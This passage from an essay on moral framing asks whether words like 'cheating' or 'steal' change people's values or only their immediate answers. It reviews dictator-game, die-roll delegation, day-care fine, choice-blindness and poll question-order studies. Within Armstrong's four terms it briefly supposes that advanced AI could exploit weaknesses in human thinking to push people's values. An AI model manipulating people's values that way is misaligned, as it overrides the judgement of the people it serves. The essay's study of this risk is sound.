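| "Demand" | about 15% |
| "Don't donate" | about 12% |
| "Don't give" | about 9% |
| "Don't boost" | 5.0% |

The four approximate figures follow from the paper's regression results. "Steal" differed clearly from every other word. "Boost" also differed clearly from "take" and "demand", but the four words in the middle of the table did not differ clearly from one another. The result conflicts less with that of Dreber and colleagues than it first seems to, because mild changes of wording did little, while "steal", an outright accusation, roughly doubled the share of people who gave up the money compared with "take".

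Capraro and Vanzo then asked 221 other people how right or wrong each option was. They put the answers on a scale from −1 to 1 and, for each word, subtracted the rating of the selfish option from that of the generous one. The bigger this gap, the more often people in the first experiment had given the money away. They estimate that increasing the gap by half a point roughly triples the odds of a generous choice. Since the raters never made the choice themselves, they weren't justifying their own behaviour.

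Capraro and Vanzo seem to go too far in arguing that beliefs play no role in decisions like this, and that any effect of the wording must therefore come from preferences. Beliefs about another player's move play no role, but the word "steal" could change beliefs about who owns the money. Participants were told only that 50 cents were available, so one who read "steal" could reasonably infer that the other person had a claim to the money. Capraro and Vanzo themselves suggest that the words may have changed people's sense of who owned it, and they acknowledge that their data don't show how the words affected moral judgement. They also warn that the effect might be weaker with much more than 50 cents at stake.

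"Steal", like "cheating", is a thick concept, but some of the other experiments that Capraro and colleagues review use words that imply less about the facts. In a trade-off game, one person chooses between an equal division of money among three people and an unequal one with a larger total. More people chose the larger total when the experimenters called it "more generous", and more chose the equal division when they called it "more fair". Neither word misdescribes the payoffs or implies that somebody owns the money. But each draws attention to a different virtue and may suggest which choice the experimenters approve of.

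People who stand to gain from such wordings seem to understand how they work. *Language-based game theory in the age of artificial intelligence* (2024) describes an experiment in which recipients in a dictator game could choose the instructions the dictator would read. A significant proportion picked a wording that was likely to earn them more money.

### Utility that depends on language

Many economic models assume that a person's utility depends on other people's payoffs as well as their own, for example because the person dislikes inequality. Capraro and colleagues point out that such models can't explain the results for "steal" and "boost", because everyone's payoffs are the same under both words. They propose that utility also depends on how people describe an action.

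Language-based games (Bjorndahl, Halpern and Pass, 2013) make this idea precise. A modeller chooses a set of sentences that could be true or false in the game. A "situation" is a complete and consistent description in those sentences, and each player's utility function assigns a number to every situation. In the paper's example, Bob wants to propose to Alice, but only if it will be a surprise. The sentences "Bob proposes" and "Alice expects Bob to propose" allow four situations. Bob's utility is 1 if he proposes when Alice doesn't expect it, or doesn't propose when she does, and 0 otherwise. Ordinary game theory is the special case in which the sentences describe only the players' moves.

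If the language's only sentence is "the student uses the software", the two versions of the exam example are the same situation, and the student must value them equally. If the language also contains "the student cheats", and the student accepts that sentence only when the adviser says it, the versions are different situations and can have different utilities.

A language can also be coarser than the world it describes. Capraro and colleagues use this to explain prices that end in .99. A shopper knows that $59.98, $59.99 and $60 are different, but may judge prices in bands such as "under $60". Crossing into the next band then matters more than any other one-cent increase. The word "cheating" may likewise group stolen papers and prediction software together.

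On this account, the student's utility function can stay the same. "Cheating" has low utility before and after the conversation, and the adviser changes only how the student describes the software. This isn't quite a change of belief about outcomes, and it is a change of value only if the student starts to rank cheating itself differently.

Like Dietrich and List's model, this one needs evidence other than the choices it is meant to explain. Capraro and colleagues suggest sentiment analysis, in which software scores a text from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). "Steal" would therefore get a low score before anyone played the game. The ratings that Capraro and Vanzo collected from separate participants serve a similar purpose. In 2022, however, Capraro and colleagues knew of no study that had measured how much of people's behaviour such models explain.

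### Words as signals of social norms

Krupka and Weber (2013) offer an account in which words don't have to enter the utility function at all. They assume that people want money and also want to do what others consider appropriate:

u(a) = v(π(a)) + γ × N(a)

π(a) is the money a person gets from action a, and v is how much that money is worth to them. N(a) is how appropriate their society considers the action, with negative numbers for disapproval. γ is how much the person cares about that.

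Suppose that 50 cents is worth 50 to a dictator and that γ is 40. If the dictator thinks people rate stealing at −0.8 and not stealing at +0.6, keeping the money is worth 50 − 32 = 18 and giving it up is worth 24, so the dictator gives it up. If giving up the money is instead called "boost" and keeping it "don't boost", the dictator may think people rate them at +0.5 and −0.2. Keeping the money is then worth 50 − 8 = 42 and giving it up is worth 20, so the dictator keeps it. These ratings are invented, but they show how a person who cares just as much about money and approval can make the opposite choice because their belief about what other people think has changed.

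Krupka and Weber measured N by showing people the possible actions and paying them for correctly guessing each action's most common rating. They found that dictators gave more when the game involved taking from a shared sum than when it involved giving, and that the ratings explained the difference. Several other teams didn't find that difference in behaviour, so it is weak evidence for the theory.

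People also have their own standards, which can differ from what they think others approve of. Capraro and colleagues give the example of a vegan who knows that most people see nothing wrong with a steak but still pays twice as much for a vegan meal. Capraro and Perc (2021) therefore replace N(a) with P(a), the person's own view of how right the action is. A label that changes N changes the person's belief about what others approve of, while one that changes P changes their own moral judgement, which is much closer to a change of value.

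Some evidence supports each version. Capraro and colleagues report that one team found that personal norms predicted cooperation in a public goods game better than social norms did, and that another found that both mattered in dictator and ultimatum games. The raters in Capraro and Vanzo's study gave their own moral judgements, which fits the personal version. But nobody asked them what they thought others would approve of, and the two answers may well have been similar.

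Punishment can also show how norms work. In *Moral labels increase cooperation and costly punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma game*, Mieth, Buchner and Bell (2021) called the two moves "I cooperate" and "I cheat" for some players and "A" and "B" for others. After each round, players could pay up to 9 cents to take ten times that amount from their partner. The researchers told players only afterwards that their partners were a computer program.

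In the first experiment, with 98 players, the partners couldn't punish anyone. The moral labels didn't change how often players cooperated, but they made players more willing to pay to punish a partner who had cheated, even when the players themselves had cheated in the same round. In the second experiment, with 93 players, the partners punished anyone who cheated a cooperator. This time the moral labels increased cooperation as well.

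Players may have cooperated more because their beliefs changed. A player whose button says "I cheat" can more easily foresee a fine than one whose button says "B". The extra punishment is harder to explain by beliefs, because players already knew what the partner had done. They also met each partner only once, so they could not benefit from changing a partner's future behaviour. The label seems to have changed how they judged the partner's move, or what they thought was the proper response to it. The first experiment also resembles the survey on fuel and steroids, in which a comparison changed people's views of others' drug use but not of their own.

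### Asking a machine for profit or for cheating

The closest tests of "cheating" versus "optimising" use a game in which people report die rolls for money. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) paid participants one cent for each point they reported over ten rolls, so reporting ten sixes earned the maximum of 60 cents. In their first study, 597 Americans either reported the rolls themselves or instructed a machine to do it. Those who used the machine either wrote a rule for each number on the die, chose a set of example reports for the machine to learn from, or set a seven-position dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

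About 95% of those who reported the rolls themselves were honest, compared with 75% of those who wrote rules, 50% of those who chose examples and 15% of those who set the dial. In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and those who did were honest at very similar rates. Köbis and colleagues think people avoid cheating partly because they don't want to see themselves as dishonest. Someone who writes "if the die shows 2, report 6" can hardly avoid noticing that they are cheating, whereas someone who sets the dial towards profit leaves the details to the machine.

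This doesn't isolate the effect of the word "profit", because the dial differed from the rules both in its wording and in how precisely people had to say what they wanted. Only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest, so anyone who chose a compromise counted as a partial cheat. Köbis and colleagues also tried the labels "not prioritize profit at all" and "fully prioritize profit" and got similar results, but neither these labels nor the original ones mention dishonesty.

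*Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation* (Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues, 2025) kept the dial, in the form of a slider, but changed its labels. For some of the 788 participants, the slider ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". For the others, it ran from "maximize honesty" to "maximize cheating". Both versions controlled the same algorithm. The actual rolls added up to 35, and the algorithm reported totals ranging from 35 at the accuracy or honesty end to 60 at the profit or cheating end. Before choosing a setting, half of each group could also see a table of what the algorithm would report at any setting.

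The share of participants who asked for fully honest reports rose from 11% with "profit" on the slider to 30% with "cheating", while the share who picked the maximum fell from 31% to 20%. Full honesty replaced the maximum as the most common choice, and the average setting fell from 4.80 to 3.56 on the seven-point scale. The table of predicted reports made no clear difference.

| How people reported or gave instructions | Cheated or asked for some cheating |
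|---|---|
| Köbis and colleagues, own reports | about 5% |
| Köbis and colleagues, written rules | about 25% |
| Köbis and colleagues, example reports | about 50% |
| Köbis and colleagues, "accuracy" to "profit" | about 85% |
| Engelmann and colleagues, "accuracy" to "profit" | 89% |
| Engelmann and colleagues, "honesty" to "cheating" | 70% |

The moral wording clearly reduced cheating, but a large majority, 70%, still cheated. Participants who saw the word "profit" considered a high setting more permissible and felt they had been more honest, although on average they had asked for more false reports. They answered these questions after choosing, so some may have been defending what they had done. Reported guilt was low under both wordings.

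Some of the effect could still come from beliefs about the algorithm. Engelmann and colleagues asked participants to predict what it would report at the setting they had chosen. Most people who had asked for inflated reports underestimated the total, but those who saw the moral wording expected a higher total than those who saw the neutral wording. If they thought each step towards "cheating" added more to the reports, they may have chosen a lower setting to get the same inflation. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because the wording had a similar effect on people who could look up the results in the table.

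Other differences between the sliders are harder to rule out. Engelmann and colleagues changed both ends at once, so "honesty" may have attracted people as much as "cheating" repelled them. People can also tell from the word "profit" which end earns more money, but not from the word "cheating". And because the labels came from the researchers, a participant who reads "maximize profit" in a paid study may assume the researchers consider that option legitimate. The label "maximize cheating" would remove that impression, and so change the participant's belief about the rules.

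A cleaner experiment would change only one word, tell everyone how the money depends on the setting, and let participants see a coin toss decide which word they get. It would also need a practice that no rule covers. The die-roll task has a rule that players must report what the die shows, so "cheating" accurately describes breaking it. The student with the prediction software has no such rule to follow, and may take the adviser's choice of word as evidence that one exists.

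## A passing answer or a value the person keeps

A student who refuses to "cheat" on Monday may have forgotten the whole conversation by Friday. To find out whether the adviser's word changed a value or only an answer, someone has to look at what the student thinks and does later. We can say that a person holds a value if it passes three tests:

1. Persistence: the person makes the same judgement later, when nobody repeats the word that prompted it.
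2. Carry-over: the person extends the judgement to new cases that resemble the old one.
3. Defence: the person gives reasons for the judgement when challenged, and keeps it after learning how it came about.

A judgement can pass one of these tests without being a value. A habit may last for years even though the person would drop it if asked about it, and a good debater can defend a view they don't hold. A judgement that passes all three may still be bad, or somebody else may have planted it.

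In the exam example, the friend asks about the tutor some weeks later, so the question tests persistence and carry-over together. The test would be better if the friend had never heard about the software, because the student would then have less reason to try to look consistent. Nobody in the example challenges the student's judgement.

### How much moral answers move anyway

People change their answers to moral questions even when the wording stays the same. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens. Participants saw pairs of invented kidney patients and chose which should get the only available kidney. The descriptions covered eight facts, such as number of dependent children, years on the waiting list and drinks per day. Each session had 60 pairs, and six of these came up twice in every session. The results cover 404 people who completed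 three to five sessions within about two weeks.

On average, people gave a different answer from their usual one between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient, and less consistent when the facts were evenly balanced. The order of the patients and of the facts changed each time, which may explain some of the inconsistency.

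These figures give a rough baseline for persistence. If a person departs from their usual answer with probability p, independently each time, two of their answers to the same question will differ with probability 2p(1 − p). That is about 11% when p is 6%, and 32% when p is 20%. A student who accepts the software in March and rejects it in April may therefore not have changed their values, so an experiment on labels needs a comparison group that hears the same word both times.

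Some of the movement was probably more than noise. Many people relied on fewer facts as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues point out that these people may have been getting tired or working out what they cared about, and that a record of choices doesn't show which.

### The day-care fine

The best-known evidence that a changed judgement can outlast its cause comes from *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), which recorded how often parents were late to collect their children from ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. The contract set closing time at four o'clock but included no penalty for lateness, and a teacher had to wait with any child still there. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centres began charging 10 shekels (just under $3) for each child collected more than ten minutes late. Twelve weeks later, they cancelled the fine without explanation.

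The table shows the average number of late collections per centre per week, calculated from the figures for each centre.

| Period | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Weeks 5–16, during the fine | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| Weeks 17–20, after the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that before the fine, parents may have thought of the waiting teacher as doing them a favour, which they shouldn't exploit. Once the extra time had a price, they could buy as much as they liked without feeling guilty. When the fine ended, they still saw the extra time as a service, but now it was free. If this is right, parents had changed their minds about what they owed the teacher, and cancelling the fine didn't reverse that. The notice on the board called the charge a "fine", which implies wrongdoing, but parents seem to have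 treated it as a price.

A change in parents' beliefs about the manager would also explain the figures. Before the fine, parents didn't know what would happen if they were late too often, and a strict manager might have excluded the child. A manager who charges 10 shekels seems lenient. Parents who value the extra time at more than 10 shekels will then come late more often, and when the fine is removed, they have no reason to think the manager has become strict. Gneezy and Rustichini modelled this formally and concluded that their data couldn't rule out either explanation. Beliefs can last as long as values, so the continued lateness after the fine ended doesn't show which of them changed.

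Parents may also have adjusted to one another. If one child is still waiting at half past four, the teacher has to stay anyway, and a second late parent adds almost nothing to the burden. Once enough parents were late, they could therefore have kept coming late because others did.

Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019), in *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, found some support for the idea that people treat paying a fine as a purchase. They paid people for agreeing to do a task. Anyone who then didn't do it kept the money but left a partner with extra work. Making people compensate the partner didn't change average performance, because people who generally cared about others did less of the work while more selfish people did more. When the payment went to the experimenter instead, so that it no longer compensated the partner, the people who cared about others became more likely to do the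 task. This helps explain why lateness rose in Haifa, but not why it stayed high after the fine ended.

Fines don't always have this effect. *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) reports that late collections in the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine fell from about 159 a month to 96 after the town introduced a fine in 2013. The town had involved parents in designing the scheme and justified it by the trouble that lateness caused staff, which may have kept parents thinking of lateness as a wrong done to someone. But the fine also rose with the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort, so parents had no reason to think a small charge was the worst that could happen. The result therefore fits both explanations of the Haifa study.

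The economist Ariel Rubinstein doubted the Haifa data. According to excerpts on Econlib, he complained in *Discussion of 'BEHAVIORAL ECONOMICS'* (2005) that nobody had checked the research assistants' records and that he couldn't get permission to talk to the teachers. In *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005), Gneezy and Rustichini then reported a second experiment with ten centres, whose managers had agreed to take Rubinstein's calls. Lateness rose again under the fine and rose further after it ended. The increase was largest among families who had often been late before. These parents may have wanted more time all along but held back out of guilt or fear of a worse penalty.

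The changed behaviour lasted for at least three or four weeks in both experiments. Neither experiment shows that parents' values changed. A fine alters what people pay as well as how they see the act, so an adviser who only changes a word might have a weaker effect.

### Arguing for an answer one never gave

Research on "choice blindness" suggests that the student might be able to explain why using the software is wrong without really thinking so. *Preference Change through Choice* (Johansson, Hall and Chater, 2011) describes the original experiment, in which people looked at pairs of photographs and chose the more attractive face. The experimenter sometimes used a card trick to hand them the other photograph, then asked why they had chosen it. Most people didn't notice the switch and readily gave reasons. Some said they had liked the earrings, although the face they had actually chosen wore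 none.

The trick also works with moral opinions. *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) used a paper questionnaire that secretly reversed some of people's answers about moral principles and current controversies. People then had to read out and discuss three statements, two of them altered. Scientific American reports that 69% accepted at least one altered statement, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once.

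People might soon forget an argument they made on the spot. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments that tested this in Sweden, with 140 and 232 people. Participants marked on a tablet how far they agreed with 12 policy statements, for example that the state should take over schools from local councils. The experimenter then went through four of the answers with them, two of which the software had moved to the other side of the scale. Half of the participants only had to say what their answer was, and the other half also had to explain it. Participants could correct any answer that looked wrong, and they corrected about half of the altered ones. Everyone rated the same statements again a few minutes later and about a week later.

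The table shows how often the new rating was on the opposite side of the scale from the person's original answer.

| When people answered again | Altered, and the person accepted it | Altered, and the person corrected it | Not altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, minutes later | 73% | 10% | 11% |
| First experiment, a week later | 41% | 10% | 12% |
| Second experiment, minutes later | 67% | 6% | 13% |
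| Second experiment, a week later | 47% | 8% | 17% |

The difference between the columns exaggerates the effect of the trick. People were more likely to correct an answer if they had been confident and had taken a strong position, so the accepted answers were mostly weaker opinions, which are more likely to cross the middle of the scale anyway. A fairer comparison includes every altered answer, corrected or not, because the software chose at random which answers to alter. Within minutes, altered answers had moved about 12 or 13 points further towards the false answer than unaltered ones on a 100-point scale. After a week, a modest difference remained, about 5 points in the first experiment and 7 in the second.

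The same problem affects a second finding. Among the altered answers that people accepted, the shift after a week was about 20 points if they had explained the answer and about 10 points if they had only confirmed it. Strandberg and colleagues conclude that arguing for a view strengthens it. However, people who had to explain their answers noticed more of the alterations, so the ones they accepted may have been on matters they cared about less. Across all the altered answers, explaining added only about 3 points, and that difference could have been due to chance. People also didn't shift further if they talked for longer about an altered answer they had accepted.

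Strandberg and colleagues believe that people often work out what they think from what they remember saying, and therefore don't see the participants as irrational. Someone with a vague memory of agreeing with a policy and clear evidence of having disagreed may reasonably settle somewhere in between. Similarly, a student who remembers refusing to use the software may conclude that they disapprove of such things, and forget that the word "cheating" came from the adviser.

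Being able to give reasons is therefore weak evidence that a person held a value before anyone asked. It is better evidence of what they will say next, since many of the answers people accepted were still reversed a week later. Strandberg and colleagues revealed the trick only after the last survey, so their results don't show whether people keep a view once they know where it came from, which is the harder part of the defence test.

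### How early choices become stable preferences

People may need some practice with a newly formed value before they carry it over to new cases. Hoeffler and Ariely propose in *Constructing Stable Preferences* (1999) that people work out what they want when a kind of choice is new to them, and that their preferences settle as they gain experience. Parents buying their first pushchair may not know whether they want a heavy, stable one or a light one. When they buy their second, they know they want a light one and consider few others.

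To study this from the beginning, Hoeffler and Ariely used unpleasant noises, which nobody had chosen between before. Each noise had a loudness, a length and a number of points, and the researchers told the 84 students that most of their pay would depend on the points. One group only read descriptions of the noises, and a second group also heard them. A third group made easy choices, such as between 0.15 and 0.13 points for the same noise. A fourth group made hard ones, such as between 0.15 points for a six-second noise and 0.40 points for a louder noise of the same length. Everyone then chose from each of the 45 possible pairs of ten new noises.

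Preferences settled fastest among students who had faced real trade-offs. Two other studies found that making a choice, and making it repeatedly, also made preferences more stable. The later noises were new, so the students were applying what they had learned about their own priorities, not just repeating earlier answers.

The exam example may work the same way. A student who hears "optimising" may think only of marks and free evenings, which makes the choice easy. A student who hears "cheating" has to weigh marks against fairness, so their refusal may become a firmer preference than the other student's acceptance. But Hoeffler and Ariely varied the choices, not the words used to describe them, and weighing up noises for points is very different from making a moral decision.

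Preferences can also become consistent around an arbitrary starting point. Johansson and colleagues describe experiments in which Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec had people think about the digits of their social security number before saying what they would pay for things such as a bottle of wine. The irrelevant digits affected the prices people named, yet people's later valuations were consistent with one another. Ariely and his colleagues call this combination "coherent arbitrariness".

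Suppose one shopper starts high and offers $30 for an ordinary wine and $40 for a better one, while another starts low and offers $12 and $16. Each pays a third more for the better wine, and neither seems confused. Someone would have to compare the two shoppers to see that their prices are partly arbitrary. Ariely and Michael Norton explain such patterns as "self-herding", in which people notice what they did before, infer that they must have had a reason, and act accordingly.

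Research on pain has produced similar results. People consistently pay more to avoid the worse of two pains, but what they will pay to avoid a particular pain depends heavily on the other pains in the experiment and on how much money they have in hand. The same person might pay 20p at one point and 40p a few minutes later to avoid the same pain. Johansson and colleagues suggest that people have little idea how to convert pain into money but still want to be consistent.

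The two students could develop in the same way. One might reject the software, the tutor and a website of past answers, and consider the website the worst of the three. The other might accept all three but still have the most doubts about the website. An AI that observed only one of these students would find consistent judgements and no sign that an adviser's choice of word had prompted them. When a judgement carries over to new cases, it has become part of how the person thinks, but it may not have started from anything they cared about.

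Johansson and colleagues caution that an arbitrary influence might have faded if people had started with preferences that mattered to them. Few people have deep convictions about the price of a bottle of wine. Many students have strong views about cheating, though perhaps not about whether using new software counts as cheating.

### Do choices create preferences or reveal them?

Psychologists have long believed that choosing something makes people like it more. In the standard experiment, which goes back to Jack Brehm in 1956, people rate several objects, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The rating of the chosen object usually goes up and that of the rejected one goes down.

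Keith Chen and Jane Risen objected that the gap between ratings can grow after a choice without any change in what people like. Suppose 100 people each give two mugs a rough first rating of 6 out of 10. If they rated accurately, half would give the first mug 7 and the second 5, and the other half would do the reverse. Everyone chooses the mug they like more. If the second ratings are accurate on average, the chosen mugs will average 7 and the rejected ones 5. The two-point gap appears even though nobody's taste has changed, because the choices reflected preferences that the first ratings hadn't captured.

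Johansson and colleagues explain that a common way of handling the data made this worse. Researchers often excluded people who chose the object they had rated lower, who made up 21% of the participants in Brehm's study. This removed people whose preferences were probably weak, but researchers couldn't identify and remove the equivalent people from the comparison group, because that group rated the objects twice without making a choice in between.

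The objection applies to the exam example. Students who refuse the software may well disapprove of the tutor later, but perhaps they were stricter all along and the refusal only revealed it. Comparing them with students who agreed can't show whether refusing made them stricter. It is safer to compare all the students who heard "cheating" with all who heard "optimising", provided that chance decided who heard which. Apart from luck, the two groups would then have been alike at the start, so a lasting difference between them must come from the word.

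Choice blindness avoids the objection in a similar way, because the experimenter, not the participant, decides which option the person seems to have chosen. Johansson and colleagues describe a version in which people chose between the same pairs of faces twice. When nobody had switched the photographs, they chose the same face again 93% of the time. After a switch, they did so only 56% of the time. This is good evidence that believing they had made a choice changed what people chose next. But 56% is close to chance, so the switch may have left most people undecided rather than given them a new preference. The change may also be brief, since Strandberg and colleagues mention another study with faces in which the effect had gone after a week.

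### Following one label through all three tests

None of these studies applies all three tests to a moral label. The day-care experiments measured persistence, but they changed a payment rather than a label. Strandberg and colleagues measured persistence and part of defence, but they misled people about their own answers and asked about the same statements each time. They say little is known about whether the method could change a person's values, for instance by making someone more altruistic. Hoeffler and Ariely measured carry-over, but in choices with no moral side. Researchers who used moral labels, such as in the experiments with "steal" and "maximize cheating", recorded what people did at the time, not what they thought weeks later.

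One experiment could cover all three tests. A coin toss would decide which word the adviser uses, as suggested earlier, but the students wouldn't know about the toss at first. Some weeks later, a person with no visible connection to the adviser would ask them about the software without using either word, and then about the tutor. Finally, the students would learn about the coin toss and have a chance to change their minds.

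If explaining a judgement strengthens it, as Strandberg and colleagues believe, students who have to defend their answer in the first week may hold it more firmly in the fourth. The experimenters would therefore have to question some students only at the end, and compare them with those who had already explained their answers.

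## Whether the person had a value before being asked

An experiment that followed one label through all three tests could show that the student now holds a value, but not what the student valued before the adviser spoke. An AI can try to recover a value that a person had before being asked, but if the person had none, it can only help to create one.

### Armstrong's four terms

Armstrong (2018), in *Defining the ways human values are messy*, distinguishes four ways in which people's values fall short of a settled ranking.

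| Term | Meaning | A version of the exam example |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory | People have firm, strong opinions that conflict. | The student firmly believes that nobody should gain an unfair advantage, and just as firmly that they owe their family the best possible marks. |
| Underdefined | People have no strong opinion, and what they think can vary greatly with the phrasing. | The student has never thought about prediction software and goes along with the adviser's word. |
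| Changeable | People's values shift, often predictably, with social pressure, group loyalty, new roles or new information. | The student accepts the software, then gets a job marking exams and comes to dislike it. |
| Manipulable | Capable people, and potentially advanced AI, can use weaknesses in human thinking to push values in a particular direction. | The company that sells the software pays the adviser to say "optimising". |

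Armstrong's use of "phrasing" includes both whether an outcome is described as lives saved or lives lost and the category in which people put a moral choice, such as "cheating" or "optimising".

Armstrong draws no sharp line between underdefined and contradictory values. A student who mildly likes both honesty and good marks may let the adviser's choice of "cheating" or "optimising" settle whether to use the software. If both likings grow stronger, the student will be torn about the software whatever the adviser calls it. Manipulable values are a subset of changeable ones, with the emphasis on somebody causing the change. Armstrong suspects that people don't notice most changes in their values, just as they don't notice most changes in their beliefs.

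The student's value in the original exam example seems underdefined, but it may not stay that way. In *Our values are underdefined, changeable and manipulable*, Armstrong points out that a value somebody picked up by accident can become very strong once others attack it. If a classmate mocks the student for refusing the software, the refusal could become a principle, even though the student would have agreed to use the software if the adviser had described it with a different word.

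### Why new technology leaves old values without an answer

Armstrong says that new technologies often open up areas where old values don't apply. People then have to define new values, often by analogy with old ones, as in the dispute over whether aeroplanes trespass on the farms below them.

The exam example shows how the analogy can settle the value. Before the software existed, a student who knew the questions in advance had usually seen a stolen paper. Someone who disapproved never had to decide whether they objected to the theft or to the advance knowledge, because the two came together. The software gives some advance knowledge without any theft. A student who compares it to a stolen paper will reject it, and one who compares it to a revision guide will accept it. Both comparisons fit all the student's past judgements about exams, so those judgements give no reason to prefer either.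 An adviser who calls using the software "cheating" has in effect chosen the stolen-paper comparison for the student.

Armstrong expects this to keep happening. Nobody today cares whether Richard the Lionheart failed in his feudal duties to the king of France, just as nobody in his time worried about reforming medical lawsuits. People will take sides on future issues that nobody can yet describe, and their views on those issues are even less settled now than their views on current ones.

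The student may still have had an answer. Perhaps an hour's thought would have shown that the theft was what mattered all along. Armstrong uses opinion polls to argue that people often have no existing value to find.

### The poll on communist and American journalists

Armstrong's main example is an American poll from the early Cold War. One question was whether the United States should let in communist reporters. The other, according to Effortmark's *Book review* of a later study, was whether a communist country like Russia should let in American reporters to send home the news as they saw it. Armstrong gives these results:

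| Question that came first | Would admit communist reporters to the US | Would have Russia admit American reporters |
|---|---|---|
| Communist reporters | 36% | 66% |
| American reporters | 73% | 90% |

Armstrong dates the poll to 1950. *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures* (Stark, Silber and colleagues, 2018) traces it to a 1948 experiment that Hyman and Sheatsley published in 1950, and gives 37% instead of 36%.

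Each person answered in only one order, so the poll didn't show anyone changing their mind. But if the two groups were alike, at least 37% of people would have answered the question about communist reporters differently in the other order. At most 36% would have said yes in both orders, and at most 27% no in both.

The usual explanation is a norm of evenhandedness. People who have just said that Russia should admit American reporters see that fairness requires the United States to admit communist reporters, and people who have just refused to admit communist reporters find it awkward to demand access for American ones. Smith (1982), in *Conditional Order Effects*, thinks the strongest question-order effects probably come from a principle that links two answers in this way.

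When other researchers repeated the experiment in 1980, they found a considerably smaller effect. Smith, in *Thoughts on the Nature of Context Effects*, breaks down the answers of 344 people, and the figures can be rearranged to show how each person answered the two questions together:

| Answers | Communist reporters first | American reporters first |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 57% | 74% |
| No to both | 33% | 14% |
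| Yes to American reporters only | 9% | 9% |
| Yes to communist reporters only | 1% | 3% |

About nine people in ten treated both sides alike, whichever question came first. The order mostly affected whether they said yes to both or no to both. Many of them therefore seem to have been fairly firmly committed to equal treatment but much less settled on whether to let reporters in. The commitment was weaker in 1948, when at least 30% of those who heard the communist question first would have admitted only the American reporters.

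This complicates Armstrong's use of the poll. People's opinion about reporters looks underdefined, but it changed because they already valued fairness. Stark and colleagues found a similar pattern with questions about whether labour unions and businesses should be free to give money to political campaigns. In 1947, 14% of Americans supported donations by businesses when that question came first, and 24% did when it followed the question about unions. Stark and colleagues repeated the experiment in ten countries between 2013 and 2015. Asking about unions first raised support for business donations by roughly 4 to 6 points in the United States, Canada, the Netherlands and Britain, where people favoured unions over businesses. It didn't clearly raise support in Germany, Norway or Sweden, where people didn't have that preference. The question order had an effect mainly where people had a preference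 that the fairness norm could correct.

### One question, twice in one survey

A more recent case came about by accident. In April 2019, interviewers asked 1,100 American adults twice in one telephone survey whether they favoured letting small business owners refuse to serve gay or lesbian people on religious grounds. Greenberg, Huff and colleagues (2021), in *Using Randomization to Learn About Framing Effects on LGBTQ Rights Questions*, report that 38% were in favour and 56% against when the question came among others on LGBTQ rights. When it came later in the survey, among questions about refusing to serve other groups such as Jews, Muslims and African Americans, 30% were in favour and 67% against.

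The questions in each set appeared in random order. When the question came first in its set, support was 42% in one set and 40% in the other, so the different answer options probably don't explain the gap. In the second set, support fell to 31% if people had first considered refusing to serve African Americans, and to 24% if they had first considered refusing to serve Muslims. Greenberg and colleagues think these people were more likely to see the refusal as discrimination.

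Altogether, 29% of people gave inconsistent answers, but the surrounding questions can't explain all of them. In a *Supplementary Appendix* on unstable survey answers, Jenke and King (2026) describe people who chose between two invented political candidates and faced the same choice again later in the survey. About 20% switched even when the candidates differed in every listed respect, including party, age and education. In another of these surveys, drawing people's attention to a topic such as age moved their first choices by up to 11 points, but did not make them noticeably more or less likely to switch. A frame can therefore push answers in one direction while people still switch at random about as often as before.

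People sometimes give an opinion that they almost certainly hadn't formed before being asked. *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) describes two surveys about proposed laws that hardly anyone could have heard of, yet 30% of people gave an opinion. When the interviewer offered "no opinion" as an answer, the figure fell to 10% or less. But even an invented answer may draw on real values, for example if someone guesses from a law's name what it would do.

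Armstrong guesses that people are most changeable on issues they have thought about least. Smith's evidence for a similar idea is thin. Question order had large effects among people with middling views on taxes and on confidence in big companies, and Smith suspected that many of them had no real opinion. But they were no less educated than others and no more likely to say "don't know", though on one of the two issues they were less likely to vote.

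### The argument that there is no "real" value

Set out step by step, Armstrong's argument is roughly this:

1. On many issues, a person's answer depends on the wording or order of the questions.
2. No wording or order has a better claim than the others to bring out the person's real answer.
3. If the person had a real value apart from these answers, something would single out the wording that reveals it.
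4. So there is no fact about which answer is the person's real value.

Armstrong doesn't state the third step, but the conclusion depends on it. Armstrong compares asking what a person's real value is to asking whether Argentina "really" won the 1986 World Cup, in which Diego Maradona punched in a goal against England. One reader replied that the answer is simply yes, but that reader was relying on an official record, and no such record exists for a person's values.

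The polls support the first step well, as long as it is a claim about many issues and not all of them. Armstrong accepts that some people in 1948 had firm views on press freedom or national security. On this account, the others held both values less firmly, and the first question brought one of the two values more strongly to mind.

The second step is more open to dispute, but Kalton and Schuman explain why it is hard to refute. If a survey asks about someone's wages, a researcher can in principle check the answer against a payslip. An opinion has no such outside check, so comparing two wordings shows that the answers differ but not which wording is better. Still, failing to find the best wording doesn't prove that there isn't one.

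Greenberg and colleagues suggest that the value a person already had could be the answer they give before other questions have framed the issue. This works well in their survey, where it gives 42% and 40%, but badly for the question about reporters. The first answers in 1948 were 36% for communist reporters and 90% for American ones, a double standard that many people gave up once they had seen both questions. Someone could prefer the second answers for that reason, but the figure for American reporters fell from 90% to 66% when that question came second, so the second answers don't agree on how open either country should be.

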